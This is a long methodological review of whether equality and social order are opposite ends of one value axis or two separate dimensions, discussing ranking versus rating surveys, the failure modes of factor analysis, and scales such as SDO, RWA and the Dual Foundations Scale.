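People in the first two groups rank both equality and social order fairly high, though they differ over which comes first. Only the lower-left group looks like one end of an axis from equality to order. The average of all the arrows puts economic security first, social order second and equality third. Many people rank both equality and order above patriotism and individualism, and describing American opinion as a contest between the two values would miss them.

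Jacoby concludes that the United States has a "culture war". The average rankings of Democrats and Republicans have a correlation of −0.45, and those of liberals and conservatives −0.38. Party and ideology had the largest effects on people's rankings, ahead of age and education, and religious commitment had the smallest. Republicans put more weight on morality, patriotism and social order, and Democrats on economic security and equality. This partisan split does not arise simply because each person's ranks add up to a fixed total. The fixed total forces a negative average correlation between values, but two people who each ranked the list at random would still be as likely to agree as to disagree.

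Another result, which Jacoby takes as strong support for two fairly unified camps, is weaker than it looks. He divided the map in half using the predicted positions of the most extreme liberal and conservative respondents, then averaged the arrows on each side. The two averages point 130 degrees apart and have lengths of 0.74 and 0.68, where 1 would mean that everyone on that side had the same arrow. But even if the arrows were spread evenly around the circle, with no camps, the averages of the two halves would point in opposite directions and each have a length of about 0.64. The differences between the parties are better evidence, because respondents chose their own party.

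People can rank a value low without disliking it. Jacoby notes that individualism scores about as well as the other values when people rate each one separately, although a third of his respondents ranked it last. Similarly, a respondent who ranks equality fifth out of seven may still care about it a good deal.

### Testing for false choices

If many people care equally about several values, their rankings of those values should be partly arbitrary. Ciuk and Jacoby (2015), in *Checking for Systematic Value Preferences Using the Method of Triads*, tested this by asking for the same comparisons more than once. In the method of triads, respondents see three values at a time and pick the most and least important. With five values there are ten triads, and each pair of values appears in three of them. A respondent who has no preference between equality and order should sometimes rank equality higher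 and sometimes order.

Ciuk and Jacoby found that Americans' choices were clearly systematic. *Measuring Value Choices* (Jacoby 2011) reports results from triads that respondents in the 2006 survey completed before the ranking. The five values included equality and social order. Of the 812 people who finished all ten triads, 83.5 per cent were consistent on at least half of the pairs, making the same choice between the two values all three times the pair came up. Someone choosing at random would do that for a quarter of the pairs on average. About 70 per cent were also transitive, meaning that if they usually chose A over B and B over C, they usually chose A over C. In a 2005 national survey with a similar set of values, the two figures were 93 and 88 per cent.

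This is good evidence that most people's rankings are not made up on the spot, but the match between the two tasks in 2006 was far from perfect. The order implied by the triads had a correlation of 0.70 with the later ranking for the typical respondent, but the correlation was negative for 12 per cent. Choices in the triads accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in where people later ranked morality, but only 20 per cent for social order, the lowest of the five values. Jacoby suspects that the mismatches reflect measurement error more than real changes of mind. Either way, a single ranking is an unreliable measure of where a particular person places social order.

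Consistent choices also reveal little about how strong a preference is. In Jacoby's model of these choices, each value has a fixed importance for a person, a random error is added each time they answer, and they choose whichever value has the higher total. If the errors are small, a person for whom equality has an importance of 8.5 and order 8 will choose equality every time. That preference is real, but it doesn't mean the person cares little about order. The triads answer the objection that people have no preference between the two values, but they don't show whether people can value both highly.

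Ciuk and Jacoby also found that triads explained more of the variation in ideology, party, approval of the president and vote choice than ratings did. This supports using relative priorities to predict which side people take in a contest between two parties. The finding is less relevant to proposals that serve both goals at once, such as the tax for police and poor schools, where the combined strength of the two values matters.

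### Inglehart's materialists and postmaterialists

The longest dispute over ratings and rankings concerns the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that rich societies are moving from materialist to postmaterialist values. In 1973, European respondents ranked twelve national goals. Factor analysis placed materialist goals, such as maintaining order, fighting crime and a stable economy, at one end of a dimension, and postmaterialist goals, such as free speech and more say at work, at the other. Equality was not among the twelve goals, so the dispute is relevant to equality and order mainly because of its method. Inglehart conceded that using factor analysis on rankings was unconventional, but argued that the negative correlation ranking creates between goals was minor with twelve goals.

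Bean and Papadakis (1994) had Australians rate twelve materialist and postmaterialist goals before ranking them. According to Hino and Imai, the ratings of all twelve goals pointed the same way on a single factor, rather than placing the two sets at opposite ends. When Bean and Papadakis extracted two factors, one was materialist and the other postmaterialist. They concluded that the ranking format had produced the opposition between the two sets.

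Inglehart had reviewed their article for the journal, which published his comments alongside it as *Polarized Priorities or Flexible Alternatives* (Inglehart 1994). He agreed with most of the analysis but not with a central part of their interpretation. He argued that values are about priorities, so a survey should make people choose, and that the rating format "systematically tends to create or inflate positive correlations". He also pointed out that their two factors were uncorrelated because they had used varimax rotation, a statistical method that makes factors uncorrelated. He was right about this, so their two-factor result could not show how materialism and postmaterialism are related. But the rotation does not explain why all twelve goals pointed the same way before it was applied.

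Hino and Imai tried to correct both formats. After Japan's 2007 upper house election, they randomly assigned respondents to rank or rate the twelve goals, so that answering in one format could not affect answers in the other. Before correction, the old disagreement reappeared. The 522 usable rankings gave a dimension with opposed ends, though the items on maintaining order and fighting crime did not clearly belong to it, and the 811 sets of ratings gave a dimension on which all the goals pointed the same way. After Hino and Imai allowed for the fixed total in the rankings and for respondents' general tendency to give high or low marks in the ratings, materialism and postmaterialism were positively correlated in both formats, at +0.42 in the rankings and +0.79 in the ratings.

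The agreement in sign is striking, but the figure for the rankings needs caution. A ranking doesn't record how much a person cares about the list as a whole, so a model can estimate the correlation between the underlying strengths only by adding assumptions, such as which goals belong to which factor. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimate may be too. The correction to the ratings assumes that a person's answering habit affects all twelve goals equally, so it may leave some of the habit in the data.

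Inglehart and his critics may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A citizen who rates order at 9 and free speech at 10 will rank free speech first. If other citizens give the opposite ratings, the rankings will show two opposed camps, even though everyone rates both goals highly. Hino and Imai make a similar point about the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, on which Inglehart drew. Maslow held that people pursue higher needs once they have met basic ones such as safety, so those who put self-expression first may still care about safety.

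A negative correlation between equality and order when people rank a short list of values is therefore weak evidence that the two are opposite ends of one axis, and a positive correlation between their ratings is weak evidence that people truly care about both. A finding that appears in both formats, after allowing for the bias of each, is much stronger evidence.

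## How factor analysis counts dimensions and where it errs

Researchers usually use factor analysis to work out how many dimensions lie behind people's ratings of statements about equality and order. The method infers a few unobserved variables, called factors, from the correlations among many answers. It can produce two factors when a population's values lie on a single axis, and it sometimes produces one factor when there are two dimensions.

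### From correlations to factors

Suppose a survey asks people how far they agree with four statements, two in favour of equality and two in favour of order. The researcher first calculates the correlation between every pair of answers and arranges the results in a table, the correlation matrix. Factor analysis then treats each answer as a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder:

x = Λf + e.

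x is the list of a person's four answers, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across people, and f is the list of that person's positions on the factors. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of weights, called loadings, with one row per statement and one column per factor. The remainder, e, is whatever is specific to each statement, including random error. The model assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, so the factors must account for all the correlation between different statements.

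Let each statement have a loading of 0.8 on its own factor, equality or order, and let φ (phi) be the correlation between the two factors. The two equality statements then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so do the two order statements. An equality statement and an order statement correlate at 0.64φ. If φ is −1, the two factors are one bipolar axis, and if φ is 0, they are uncorrelated.

To choose the number of factors, researchers usually look at the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the answers one combination of those answers accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of statements. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue of at least 1, so each factor kept accounts for at least as much variation as a single statement.

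| Correlation between the factors (φ) | Eigenvalues | Factors under Kaiser's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64, 1.64, 0.36, 0.36 | Two |
| −0.5 | 2.28, 1.00, 0.36, 0.36 | Two, but only just |
| −0.6 | 2.41, 0.87, 0.36, 0.36 | One |
| −1 | 2.92, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | One |

When φ is −0.6, Kaiser's rule gives a single factor, although 64 per cent of the variation in one value is unrelated to the other. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015) note in *Risky Business* that the rule is the most common in applied research even though methodologists almost unanimously reject it. One alternative is the scree test, which plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps the factors before the curve flattens. Another is parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would produce.

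The next step is rotation, because when there are two or more factors, many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well. If φ is 0, one solution has an equality factor, on which the equality statements load 0.8 and the order statements 0, and an order factor with the reverse loadings. An equally good solution has a general factor, on which all four statements load 0.57, and a bipolar factor, on which the equality statements load +0.57 and the order statements −0.57. The general factor corresponds to the sum of the two values and the bipolar factor to their difference. A bipolar factor in a published table therefore does not prove that two values are opposed, because another rotation might remove it.

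Some rotations, including the varimax method that Bean and Papadakis used, force the factors to be uncorrelated. If the true φ is −0.5, such a rotation gives each statement a loading of 0.77 on its own factor and −0.21 on the other. Only the small negative loadings then show the opposition, and many researchers ignore loadings of that size. Oblique rotations let the factors correlate and can recover the −0.5.

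In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which statements belong to which factor, fits a one-factor and a two-factor model, and compares them. The usual measure of misfit, chi-square, increases with sample size and with the gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. The one-factor model is the two-factor model with the factor correlation φ fixed at −1 or +1, so it can never fit better. If adding the second factor reduces chi-square by more than chance would explain, the researcher rejects the one-factor model. But this shows only that φ is not exactly −1 or +1. In a large sample, the researcher could reject the one-factor model whether φ is −0.95 or 0, so the estimate of φ is more informative than the test result.

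### Random error and habits of answering

Suppose each person has a position t on a single axis from order to equality. Their equality score is x = t + e₁ and their order score is y = −t + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not random error. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.6, a true correlation of −1 appears as

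−1 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = −0.6.

One score now accounts for only 36 per cent of the variation in the other, so a researcher might conclude that the two values are mostly separate.

Factor analysis largely corrects for this if there are several statements for each value, because the random error goes into e and φ describes the factors without it. The danger is greatest for someone who only correlates two short scales. Psychologists have long had a similar dispute about moods. Green, Goldman and Salovey argued in 1993 that error was hiding the opposition between happiness and sadness, and after allowing for it they estimated the correlation at −0.84 in one study. *On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect*, a reply to them, agrees that happiness and sadness form a largely bipolar dimension but finds that positive and negative activation are relatively independent. So the result depended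 on which moods the researchers paired. The result for equality and order could similarly depend on how researchers define order, since safety and conformity may relate differently to equality.

A response style is harder to remove than random error. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit called acquiescence. If a is the strength of a person's habit, and it is unrelated to t, then

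x = t + a and y = −t + a.

The covariance of x and y is Var(a) − Var(t), where a is the respondent's habit of agreeing (acquiescence) and t is their position. The correlation is therefore zero when the habit varies as much as the position, and −0.5 when the habit has a third of the position's variance. Acquiescence makes every correlation between statements more positive, including those that should be strongly negative.

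Adding more statements of the same kind does not help, because the habit affects all of them. Suppose position and habit each account for 40 per cent of the variance of every answer, and random error accounts for the other 20 per cent. Two equality statements then correlate at 0.8, as do two order statements, while an equality statement and an order statement correlate at zero. Two independent values would give exactly the same matrix. Problems of this size do occur in large surveys. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a study of Brazilian public school students, reports that acquiescence usually produced two factors, one for positive items and one for negative items.

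In this model x + y equals 2a, so the sum of the two scores measures only the habit. Alwin and Krosnick made the same assumption about the sum of their rating factors. The equations would be the same if a were instead a real tendency to care about values in general.

### Statements with a position on the line

The factor model also assumes that the further a person is towards one end of a factor, the more they agree with the statements that load on it. This suits a test of ability, where better students get more answers right, but it often fails for opinions. Polak (2011), in *Item analysis of single-peaked response data*, gives the example of a statement that capital punishment is justified only for premeditated murder. Moderate supporters of the death penalty agree with it. Opponents disagree, and so do the strongest supporters, who object to the word "only". An unfolding model instead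 assumes that people agree most with statements close to their own position and less with statements further away in either direction.

Imagine five people at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a line from equality to order, and five statements at the same positions. The statement at −2 is that equality should always come first, the one at 0 is that the two values deserve equal weight, and the one at 2 is that order should always come first. Let a person at p agree with a statement at s to the degree

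16 − (p − s)².

| Person's position | Statement at −2 | Statement at −1 | Statement at 0 | Statement at 1 | Statement at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| −1 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| 0 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

There is no error in these answers, and one number per person determines all of them. Yet multiplying out the formula gives

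16 − s² + 2sp − p².

For any one statement, 16 − s² is the same for everyone, so people's answers differ only because of the two terms that contain p and p². In this group p and p² are uncorrelated, because people are spread evenly on both sides of zero. Factor analysis can only add up straight-line effects, so it needs two uncorrelated factors. The first is a person's position, and the second is how moderate they are. Their eigenvalues are 3.32 and 1.68, and the other three are zero, so Kaiser's rule keeps both factors.

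The statements, in order, have loadings of −0.96, −0.86, 0, 0.86 and 0.96 on the first factor. All of them have positive loadings on the second, and the middle statement has the highest. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees makes them look even more like two separate values. The two equality statements then have loadings of 0.88 and 0.97 on one factor, the two order statements have the same loadings on the other, and the middle statement has a loading of 0.71 on both.

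Van Schuur and Kiers (1994), in *Why Factor Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts*, explain that researchers who expect one bipolar dimension often find this extra factor and interpret the result as two unrelated dimensions. Methodologists had pointed out the problem in the early 1960s, but it was still not widely known thirty years later. Its severity depends on the statements: if we drop the middle one from the example, the second eigenvalue falls to 0.68 and Kaiser's rule keeps only one factor. A survey of blunt statements for and against something is therefore less likely to produce this error than one that includes qualified opinions.

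### Scales that cover only part of the line

Scales that measure opposites need not have a correlation near −1, even when people answer without error and no statement is in the middle. Suppose people's positions on a single line from equality to order are normally distributed around zero, with order on the positive side. An order scale measures how far a person is on the order side, and everyone on the equality side scores zero. An equality scale does the reverse. On a graph of one score against the other, everyone lies on one of the two axes, so the points form an L.

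To find the correlation, take B to have a standard deviation of 1. Each scale then has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and an average square of ½. Because everyone scores zero on at least one scale, the average product of the scores is zero. The covariance is therefore −1/(2π), each variance is ½ − 1/(2π), and dividing one by the other gives

r = −1/(π − 1) ≈ −0.467.

*Testing bipolarity* (*Psychological Methods*, 2024) builds a general model of opposites on this idea. Researchers usually expect true opposites to have a correlation near −1, to load on the same factor, and to have equal and opposite relations with any outside variable. Under the general model, these predictions are correct only in restrictive circumstances that are unlikely in practice. The article also rejects the argument that scores above zero on both scales rule out a single axis, because the two scales may overlap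 in the middle.

In *Supplement A* to that article, Barchard, Carroll and colleagues simulated other ways of dividing the line. If one scale covers 10 per cent of people and the other covers the remaining 90 per cent, the correlation is −0.36. If each covers 40 per cent, leaving a fifth of people scoring zero on both, it is −0.33. If each covers 80 per cent, so that they overlap, it is −0.88. These figures include no random error, which would usually bring the correlation still closer to zero.

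The simulations affect how to interpret people who rate both equality and order as extremely important. If many people give both values the maximum rating, some of them may be near the middle of a single axis, but the scale is too short to show which way they lean. A large group that rates both values highly is better evidence of two dimensions when the scale allows higher ratings than most people give.

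Lloret Segura and González Romá, in *Medición de constructos bipolares mediante escalas tipo Likert*, found weak correlations of this kind among 298 employees of a Spanish government office. Each employee reported how often they felt moods from three supposedly bipolar pairs. Scores for the opposite moods correlated at −0.52 for tension and relaxation, −0.43 for depression and enthusiasm, and −0.29 for fatigue and vigour, and the last two pairs split into two factors. Their explanation was that an employee who said they were never enthusiastic was reporting a lack of enthusiasm, not necessarily depression. But they accept that factor analysis cannot distinguish two halves of one dimension from two separate dimensions that are weakly opposed.

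Part of the difficulty is that disagreement with a survey item is ambiguous. Barchard and Russell (2020), in *Why Factor Analyses with Negatively Keyed Items Fail*, point out that people who disagree with "I like cats" may dislike cats, be allergic to them or have no feelings about them. Similarly, someone who disagrees that order is important may put equality first, put freedom first, or have little interest in politics.

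### How often surveys produce too many factors

Van der Eijk and Rose measured how often factor analysis goes wrong when there is only one dimension. They simulated 2,400 surveys, each with 2,000 respondents placed along a single line. Each survey had 5, 8 or 10 statements with five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements were drawn at random from a pool of 27 that differed in how easily people would agree with them. They also varied the amount of random error and the distribution of people along the line, which could be normal, skewed, uniform or two-peaked. The data contained no acquiescence or unfolding.

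The table shows how often common methods gave more than one factor for ten statements. The first two results columns use ordinary correlations. The last uses polychoric correlations, which estimate how closely the continuous opinions behind the five answer categories are related.

| Spread of people along the line | Kaiser's rule | Parallel analysis | Parallel analysis, polychoric |
|---|---|---|---|
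| Normal | 55% | 36% | 5% |
| Skewed | 63% | 43% | 16% |
| Even | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Two-peaked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only five statements, none of these methods was wrong more than 6 per cent of the time. An automated version of the scree test never gave too many factors, but other studies suggest that it may give too few.

Formal tests of fit did far worse. Van der Eijk and Rose compared the one-factor and two-factor models by chi-square, using a very strict threshold for rejection. They would still have rejected the correct one-factor model in at least 97 per cent of surveys in every condition. For five statements and ordinary correlations, adding an unnecessary second factor improved the fit greatly, cutting the average chi-square from 510 to 11. Confirmatory models did little better. In conditions like these, rejecting the one-factor model is almost no evidence for a second dimension,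 because it happens nearly every time there is only one dimension.

The main cause is that some statements are much more popular than others. Suppose 90 per cent of people agree with a mild statement in favour of order, 10 per cent agree with an extreme one, and everyone who agrees with the extreme statement also agrees with the mild one. Both statements measure the same thing perfectly, yet their correlation is only 0.11. Factor analysis then tends to group popular statements into one factor and unpopular statements into another. This is a particular risk when comparing order with equality, because nearly everyone approves of order in some form, while opinion on equality is often more divided. Van der Eijk and Rose recommend factor analysis only for statements with very similar patterns of answers. They prefer models designed for ordered categories, and report that one such model, the Mokken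 model, wrongly excluded an item from the common dimension only 0.7 per cent of the time.

These simulation results do not show that published two-dimensional findings are generally wrong. All the simulated data had one dimension, so the study could not measure how often the same methods miss a real second dimension.

### When two dimensions look like one

Factor analysis can merge two partly separate values into one factor when they share a cause. Suppose a person's party either raises their concern for equality and lowers their concern for order, or does the reverse, and this accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each value. The other 40 per cent comes from upbringing and experience and is unrelated across the two values. The correlation between the values is then −0.6, and in the earlier four-statement survey Kaiser's rule would give a single bipolar factor, even though the values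 are uncorrelated among supporters of the same party.

This is the same −0.6 that a perfect opposition gave when measured with reliabilities of 0.6. Here, however, the unexplained 40 per cent is a lasting part of what each person values. Unlike random error, it should reappear if researchers ask again a month later with new statements about the same two values.

Wording can also create a single factor. Suppose q and o are people's independent positions on equality and order, and a is acquiescence, their tendency to agree with statements whatever the content. If their answers are x = q + a and y = o + a, and the three parts vary equally and independently, acquiescence alone gives x and y a correlation of +0.5. *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*, a study of workplace surveys, warns that acquiescence inflates the relationship between different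 concepts when all the statements about them are positive. Overlapping content also inflates the correlation. A statement that the law should be firm and identical for everyone could belong on either scale, and if a researcher puts it on both, some of the correlation between the scales is that statement's correlation with itself.

### Telling the cases apart

Any test should start from answers without a fixed total, since rankings and centred ratings create opposition of their own. Researchers can then deal with acquiescence by balancing the wording, so that half of the statements on each value are in favour of it and half are against. Let x′ be the answer to a statement against equality and y′ the answer to one against order. Apart from random error,

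x = q + a, x′ = −q + a, y = o + a, y′ = −o + a.

Subtracting removes the habit from both, giving x − x′ = 2q and y − y′ = 2o. However strong the habit is, the correlation between these two differences is −1 if equality and order are opposite ends of one axis and 0 if they are independent. The sum x + x′ equals 2a and measures the habit alone.

The method assumes that people are equally inclined to agree with both kinds of statement. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this improbable, partly because reversed statements often contain a negation. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values and gender roles in Europe, uses balanced statements in a fuller model. The model has two factors for the values, which may correlate with each other, and a third for acquiescence, which has the same loading on every statement and no correlation with the other two. Fixing the loadings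 keeps the third factor from absorbing real opinions. This model is hard to apply to simple importance ratings, because "how important is order to you?" has no natural reverse.

A survey can test for unfolding only if it includes statements from the middle of the line, because people at opposite extremes may give these the same answer. Survey designers often discard them for that same reason, following a scoring method that the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932. If four statements run from one end of the line to the other, people on an unfolding scale agree with neighbouring ones, such as the first two, the middle two or the last two. On an ordinary cumulative scale, anyone who agrees with a demanding statement also agrees with all the easier ones.

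Correlations between statements can also help distinguish one axis from two dimensions. *Two types of single-peaked data* (Polak, Heiser and de Rooij, 2009) describes how, under an unfolding model like the one in the example, correlations fall steadily from positive to negative as statements get further apart. In the five-person example, the statement at −2 has correlations of 0.97, 0.28, −0.68 and −0.84 with the other four. Two independent values would instead produce two clusters of statements, with correlations near zero between the clusters.

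For scales that cover only part of a line, Barchard and Russell recommend methods for censored data. These methods treat a score of zero as "zero or less" and estimate what the correlation would be if both scales covered the whole line. The estimates are accurate only if the zeros are not too numerous and the underlying positions are roughly normal, so they could be wrong for an unusual population. A question with equality at one end and order at the other avoids the zeros, but using one means assuming the opposition that the researcher wants to test.

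Outside variables can distinguish one axis from two even when acquiescence has brought the correlation between the scales to zero. If x = t + a and y = −t + a, and z is a choice unrelated to acquiescence, such as a vote, then x and y have equal and opposite covariances with z. Random error in one scale shrinks its correlations, but by the same proportion for every such z. For example, if support for a redistributive tax correlates at 0.4 with the equality score and −0.2 with the order score, then any other such choice that correlates at 0.2 with the equality score should correlate at −0.1 with the order score. If equality and order are separate values, this ratio can differ from one choice to another. The equality score might predict support for the tax but not views on police budgets, while the order score predicts views on police budgets but not support for the tax.

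Small departures from a constant ratio are weak evidence of a second dimension. Van der Eijk and Rose warn that differences in the popularity of statements can produce them. Scales that cover different parts of a single axis can produce them too. If the two scales cover opposite halves of the axis and a choice depends only on a person's order score, the choice's correlation with the equality score will be −0.467 times its correlation with the order score. That is weaker than a perfect mirror image but well away from zero. A single axis therefore has difficulty explaining why each value would strongly predict choices that the other does not predict at all.

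## What separate scales for equality and order show

If equality and order are separate values, researchers should be able to measure each on its own scale, find little correlation between the two scores, and show that each score predicts things the other does not. Psychologists have been trying to do this for about fifty years, though the best-known early attempt had no scale for order.

### Freedom, equality and the missing value

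Milton Rokeach argued in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973) that political ideologies differ mainly in the importance they give to freedom and equality. Part of his evidence came from samples of writing by socialist authors, Hitler, Lenin and the American conservative Barry Goldwater. He counted how favourably each sample referred to 17 values and ranked the values accordingly. Freedom and equality came first and second in the socialist texts, and sixteenth and seventeenth in Hitler's. Goldwater's text had freedom first and equality sixteenth, while Lenin's had equality first and freedom last.

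Rokeach picked these texts to represent four ideologies, so they are weak evidence about ordinary voters. When he surveyed Americans in 1968, supporters of different presidential candidates ranked equality very differently but ranked freedom about the same. He concluded that American politics varied mainly along the equality dimension, one of the two in his model.

His survey was also poorly suited to studying order. *Values Theory and Research* explains that respondents rank 36 values in two separate sets of 18. One set contains ways of behaving, such as politeness and obedience, and the other contains ends, such as freedom, equality and peace, so respondents do not have to rank equality against obedience. The second set includes national security but not social order.

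Swedlow and Wyckoff (2009) added order as a value to the model in a study of American public opinion. They used four types of citizen, based on whether a person prefers freedom or order and whether they prefer freedom or equality.

| | Prefers order to freedom | Prefers freedom to order |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers equality to freedom | Communitarian | Liberal |
| Prefers freedom to equality | Conservative | Libertarian |

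Liberals and conservatives fit easily on a line from equality to order. Communitarians would give up freedom for either value and libertarians would give it up for neither, so neither group has an obvious place on the line.

A large number of communitarians and libertarians does not, however, prove that equality and order are independent. If people ranked the three values at random, freedom would come last for a third of them, who would all be communitarians, and first for another third, who would all be libertarians. Only the remaining third would be liberals or conservatives. This pattern arises because equality and order are both compared with freedom. If ratings of the three values are independent and have equal variance, "equality minus freedom" and "order minus freedom" have a correlation of +0.5, because the freedom rating supplies half the variance of each difference. Ranking equality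 against order has the opposite effect and lowers their correlation.

### Harmony and security

In *Beyond Rokeach's equality-freedom model*, Valerie Braithwaite avoided this problem by measuring order directly. She replaced freedom and equality with two broader scales, "international harmony and equality" and "national strength and order", on which people rate the importance of social goals. The first scale includes equal opportunity, greater economic equality and a world at peace, and the second includes national greatness, national security and the rule of law. Order here therefore mostly means safety under law, with some national pride, and has little to do with conformity to custom.

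Braithwaite found that the two orientations were independent in five samples. Each was related in the expected way to other values, social attitudes, voting and political activism. People rated the goals rather than ranked them, so a high score on one orientation did not require a low score on the other.

A habit of giving high or low marks to everything could still have hidden some opposition. Let s be the share of each score's variance that comes from this habit, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the two orientations without it. If the habit is unrelated to either orientation, the observed correlation is

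r = (1 − s)ρ + s.

If the observed correlation r is zero, the underlying correlation is ρ = −s/(1 − s), where s is the share of the variance that a habit accounts for. A habit that accounts for a fifth of the variance would hide a correlation of −0.25, one that accounts for a third would hide −0.5, and one that accounts for half would hide a perfect negative correlation.

One of Braithwaite's later results makes it unlikely that the habit of rating everything high or low is that large. Her relativists, who rate both harmony and security low, were more willing to support voting out of self-interest than her dualists, who rate both high. If the relativists just gave everything low ratings, they would have been less willing to support it. The difference between the groups therefore seems to reflect, at least partly, what they care about.

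Braithwaite argues that the left–right line applies more to political action than to private thought. Parties and parliaments make people choose, and the line serves as a rule of thumb when no other option is apparent. Privately, people can hold both protective and humanitarian values. How liberal or conservative they are depends on which orientation is stronger, and by how much. So a left–right question can predict policy views well even if the two orientations are uncorrelated, because it measures the difference between them.

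The policy views of the four groups fit this account. In her 1998 study, Braithwaite found that people high on only one orientation had strong, consistent left–right preferences. Dualists and relativists supported a compassionate and just society but were wary of people unwilling to play by its rules. Someone with this outlook might want both generous unemployment benefits and strict checks for fraud. Braithwaite later described dualists as potential "bridge builders" between left and right, who show compassion until it risks exploitation. Relativists are more likely to want the details of each case, and they show little commitment to making democracy work. A government trying to win over the centre would need different arguments for the two groups, even where they favour the same policy.

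### Dominance and authoritarianism

Most recent research uses a different pair of scales, social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA). SDO measures support for inequality and dominance between social groups. For example, people rate how far they agree that an ideal society needs some groups at the top and others at the bottom. RWA measures support for traditional norms, strong leadership and punishment of people who deviate. In one item, people judge whether everyone must strictly follow "God's laws about abortion, pornography, and marriage" before it is too late. Because a high SDO score indicates opposition to equality, a positive correlation between SDO and RWA means that people who value equality tend to care less about this kind of order.

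The two scales came from separate lines of research, and psychologists paired them only later. John Duckitt (2001) proposed that they reflect two different views of the world. In his account, people with tough-minded personalities, especially in unequal and competitive surroundings, come to see the world as a jungle in which the strong win. They want their own group to be among the winners, so they score high on SDO. People who value conformity, especially if they live with threats, come to see the world as dangerous. They want someone to keep control, so they score high on RWA. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, a churchgoer who fears crime may still want generous pensions for everyone.

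Duckitt's theory implies that the two scales should predict hostility towards different groups, and Duckitt and Sibley (2007) found this when they asked New Zealand students about a long list of groups. RWA predicted dislike of groups that seem to threaten safety, such as drug dealers. SDO predicted dislike of low-status groups, such as unemployed people. Both predicted dislike of protesters and other dissidents, who can seem to threaten both public order and the social hierarchy. If the scales were two noisy measures of a single axis, the strength of one scale's predictions relative to the other's should have been roughly the same for all these groups.

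Economic and social policy views also have different causes. In *Understanding the determinants of political ideology*, Feldman and Johnston (2014) argue that at least two dimensions are needed to explain Americans' preferences on domestic policy, an economic one that covers issues such as taxes and welfare and a social one that covers issues such as abortion. They found that the two had vastly different determinants across a wide range of variables. Other studies link economic conservatism to low agreeableness, and social conservatism to low openness to experience and a need for firm answers.

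A single dimension can hide such causes altogether. Suppose a trait makes people 0.3 standard deviations more conservative on social questions and 0.3 less conservative on economic ones. A researcher who averages the two will find no effect on ideology. Feldman and Johnston also found that the structure of ideology varies from person to person, so one correlation for a whole country may describe many of its citizens poorly.

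Evidence from policy attitudes is indirect, because attitudes to policies are not values. A voter who cares a great deal about equality may still oppose a new tax because the government wastes money. Policies also vary by country and decade. Still, if equality and order were two ends of one scale and the main source of economic and social views, the same traits should influence both kinds of views.

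A different weakness of SDO and RWA is that their content overlaps. The item about God's laws combines strictness, religion and a conservative position on three American controversies. A secular citizen who wants firm policing and obedience to the law may well reject it. The religiosity factor of another American scale of political viewpoints correlated at 0.72 with the part of RWA that concerns conventional norms.

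Overlap of this kind can make two unrelated values look connected. Let an RWA score be the sum of support for social control, c, and general right-wing attitudes, w, which are independent and vary equally. If support for inequality is unrelated to c but has a correlation of 0.6 with w, its correlation with the RWA score is

0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42.

All of that correlation comes from the right-wing content. This objection therefore weakens SDO and RWA as evidence that equality and order are opposed. It does much less damage to the case for two dimensions, because scales without that content would be less correlated. SDO is also narrower than opposition to equality, since someone can reject any hierarchy between ethnic groups and still accept large differences in income.

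### The Dual Foundations Scale

In *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample*, Lavender Forsyth and colleagues present the Dual Foundations Scale, which they designed to avoid both problems. It has four items on inequality and six on social control. Each item describes a situation, which people rate on a slider from 0 ("very bad") to 100 ("very good"). One inequality item describes Americans who get a lot of resources and share none of them with other Americans. One social control item describes a country where everyone must follow all the rules all the time, and others concern harsh punishment and obedience to leaders. None mentions religion, a political party or "law and order". Half of the items on each dimension describe more inequality or control, and half describe less.

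The researchers recruited 501 Americans online in August 2020 and kept 489. Everyone answered the questions twice, once about America and once about their own family, with "family members" in place of "Americans". They then compared three models of the answers. The first had separate factors for inequality and social control, and the second had only one factor. The third had two factors that grouped the items by whether their wording described more or less of the trait.

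| Version and model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation, inequality and social control | 0.968 | 0.045 | 0.058 |
| Nation, one factor | 0.694 | 0.139 | 0.133 |
| Nation, wording | 0.695 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Family, inequality and social control | 0.987 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| Family, one factor | 0.690 | 0.139 | 0.136 |
| Family, wording | 0.691 | 0.141 | 0.135 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better a model fits than one in which no two items are correlated, and 1 is the best score. The other two columns measure misfit, so lower is better. RMSEA adjusts for the complexity of the model, and SRMR is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. By the usual standards, a good model has a CFI above 0.95, an RMSEA below 0.06 and an SRMR below 0.08. The model with inequality and social control meets all three standards in both versions,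 and the other two models fail badly. The poor fit of the wording model suggests that a habit of agreeing does not explain why the items split into two groups.

The correlation between the factors is more informative than fit statistics alone, because van der Eijk and Rose's simulations show that formal tests readily reject a correct one-factor model. Support for inequality had a fairly weak positive correlation with support for social control in the national version, and the two were not reliably correlated in the family version. SDO and RWA had a stronger positive correlation in the same sample, which the researchers suggest may be because their content overlaps.

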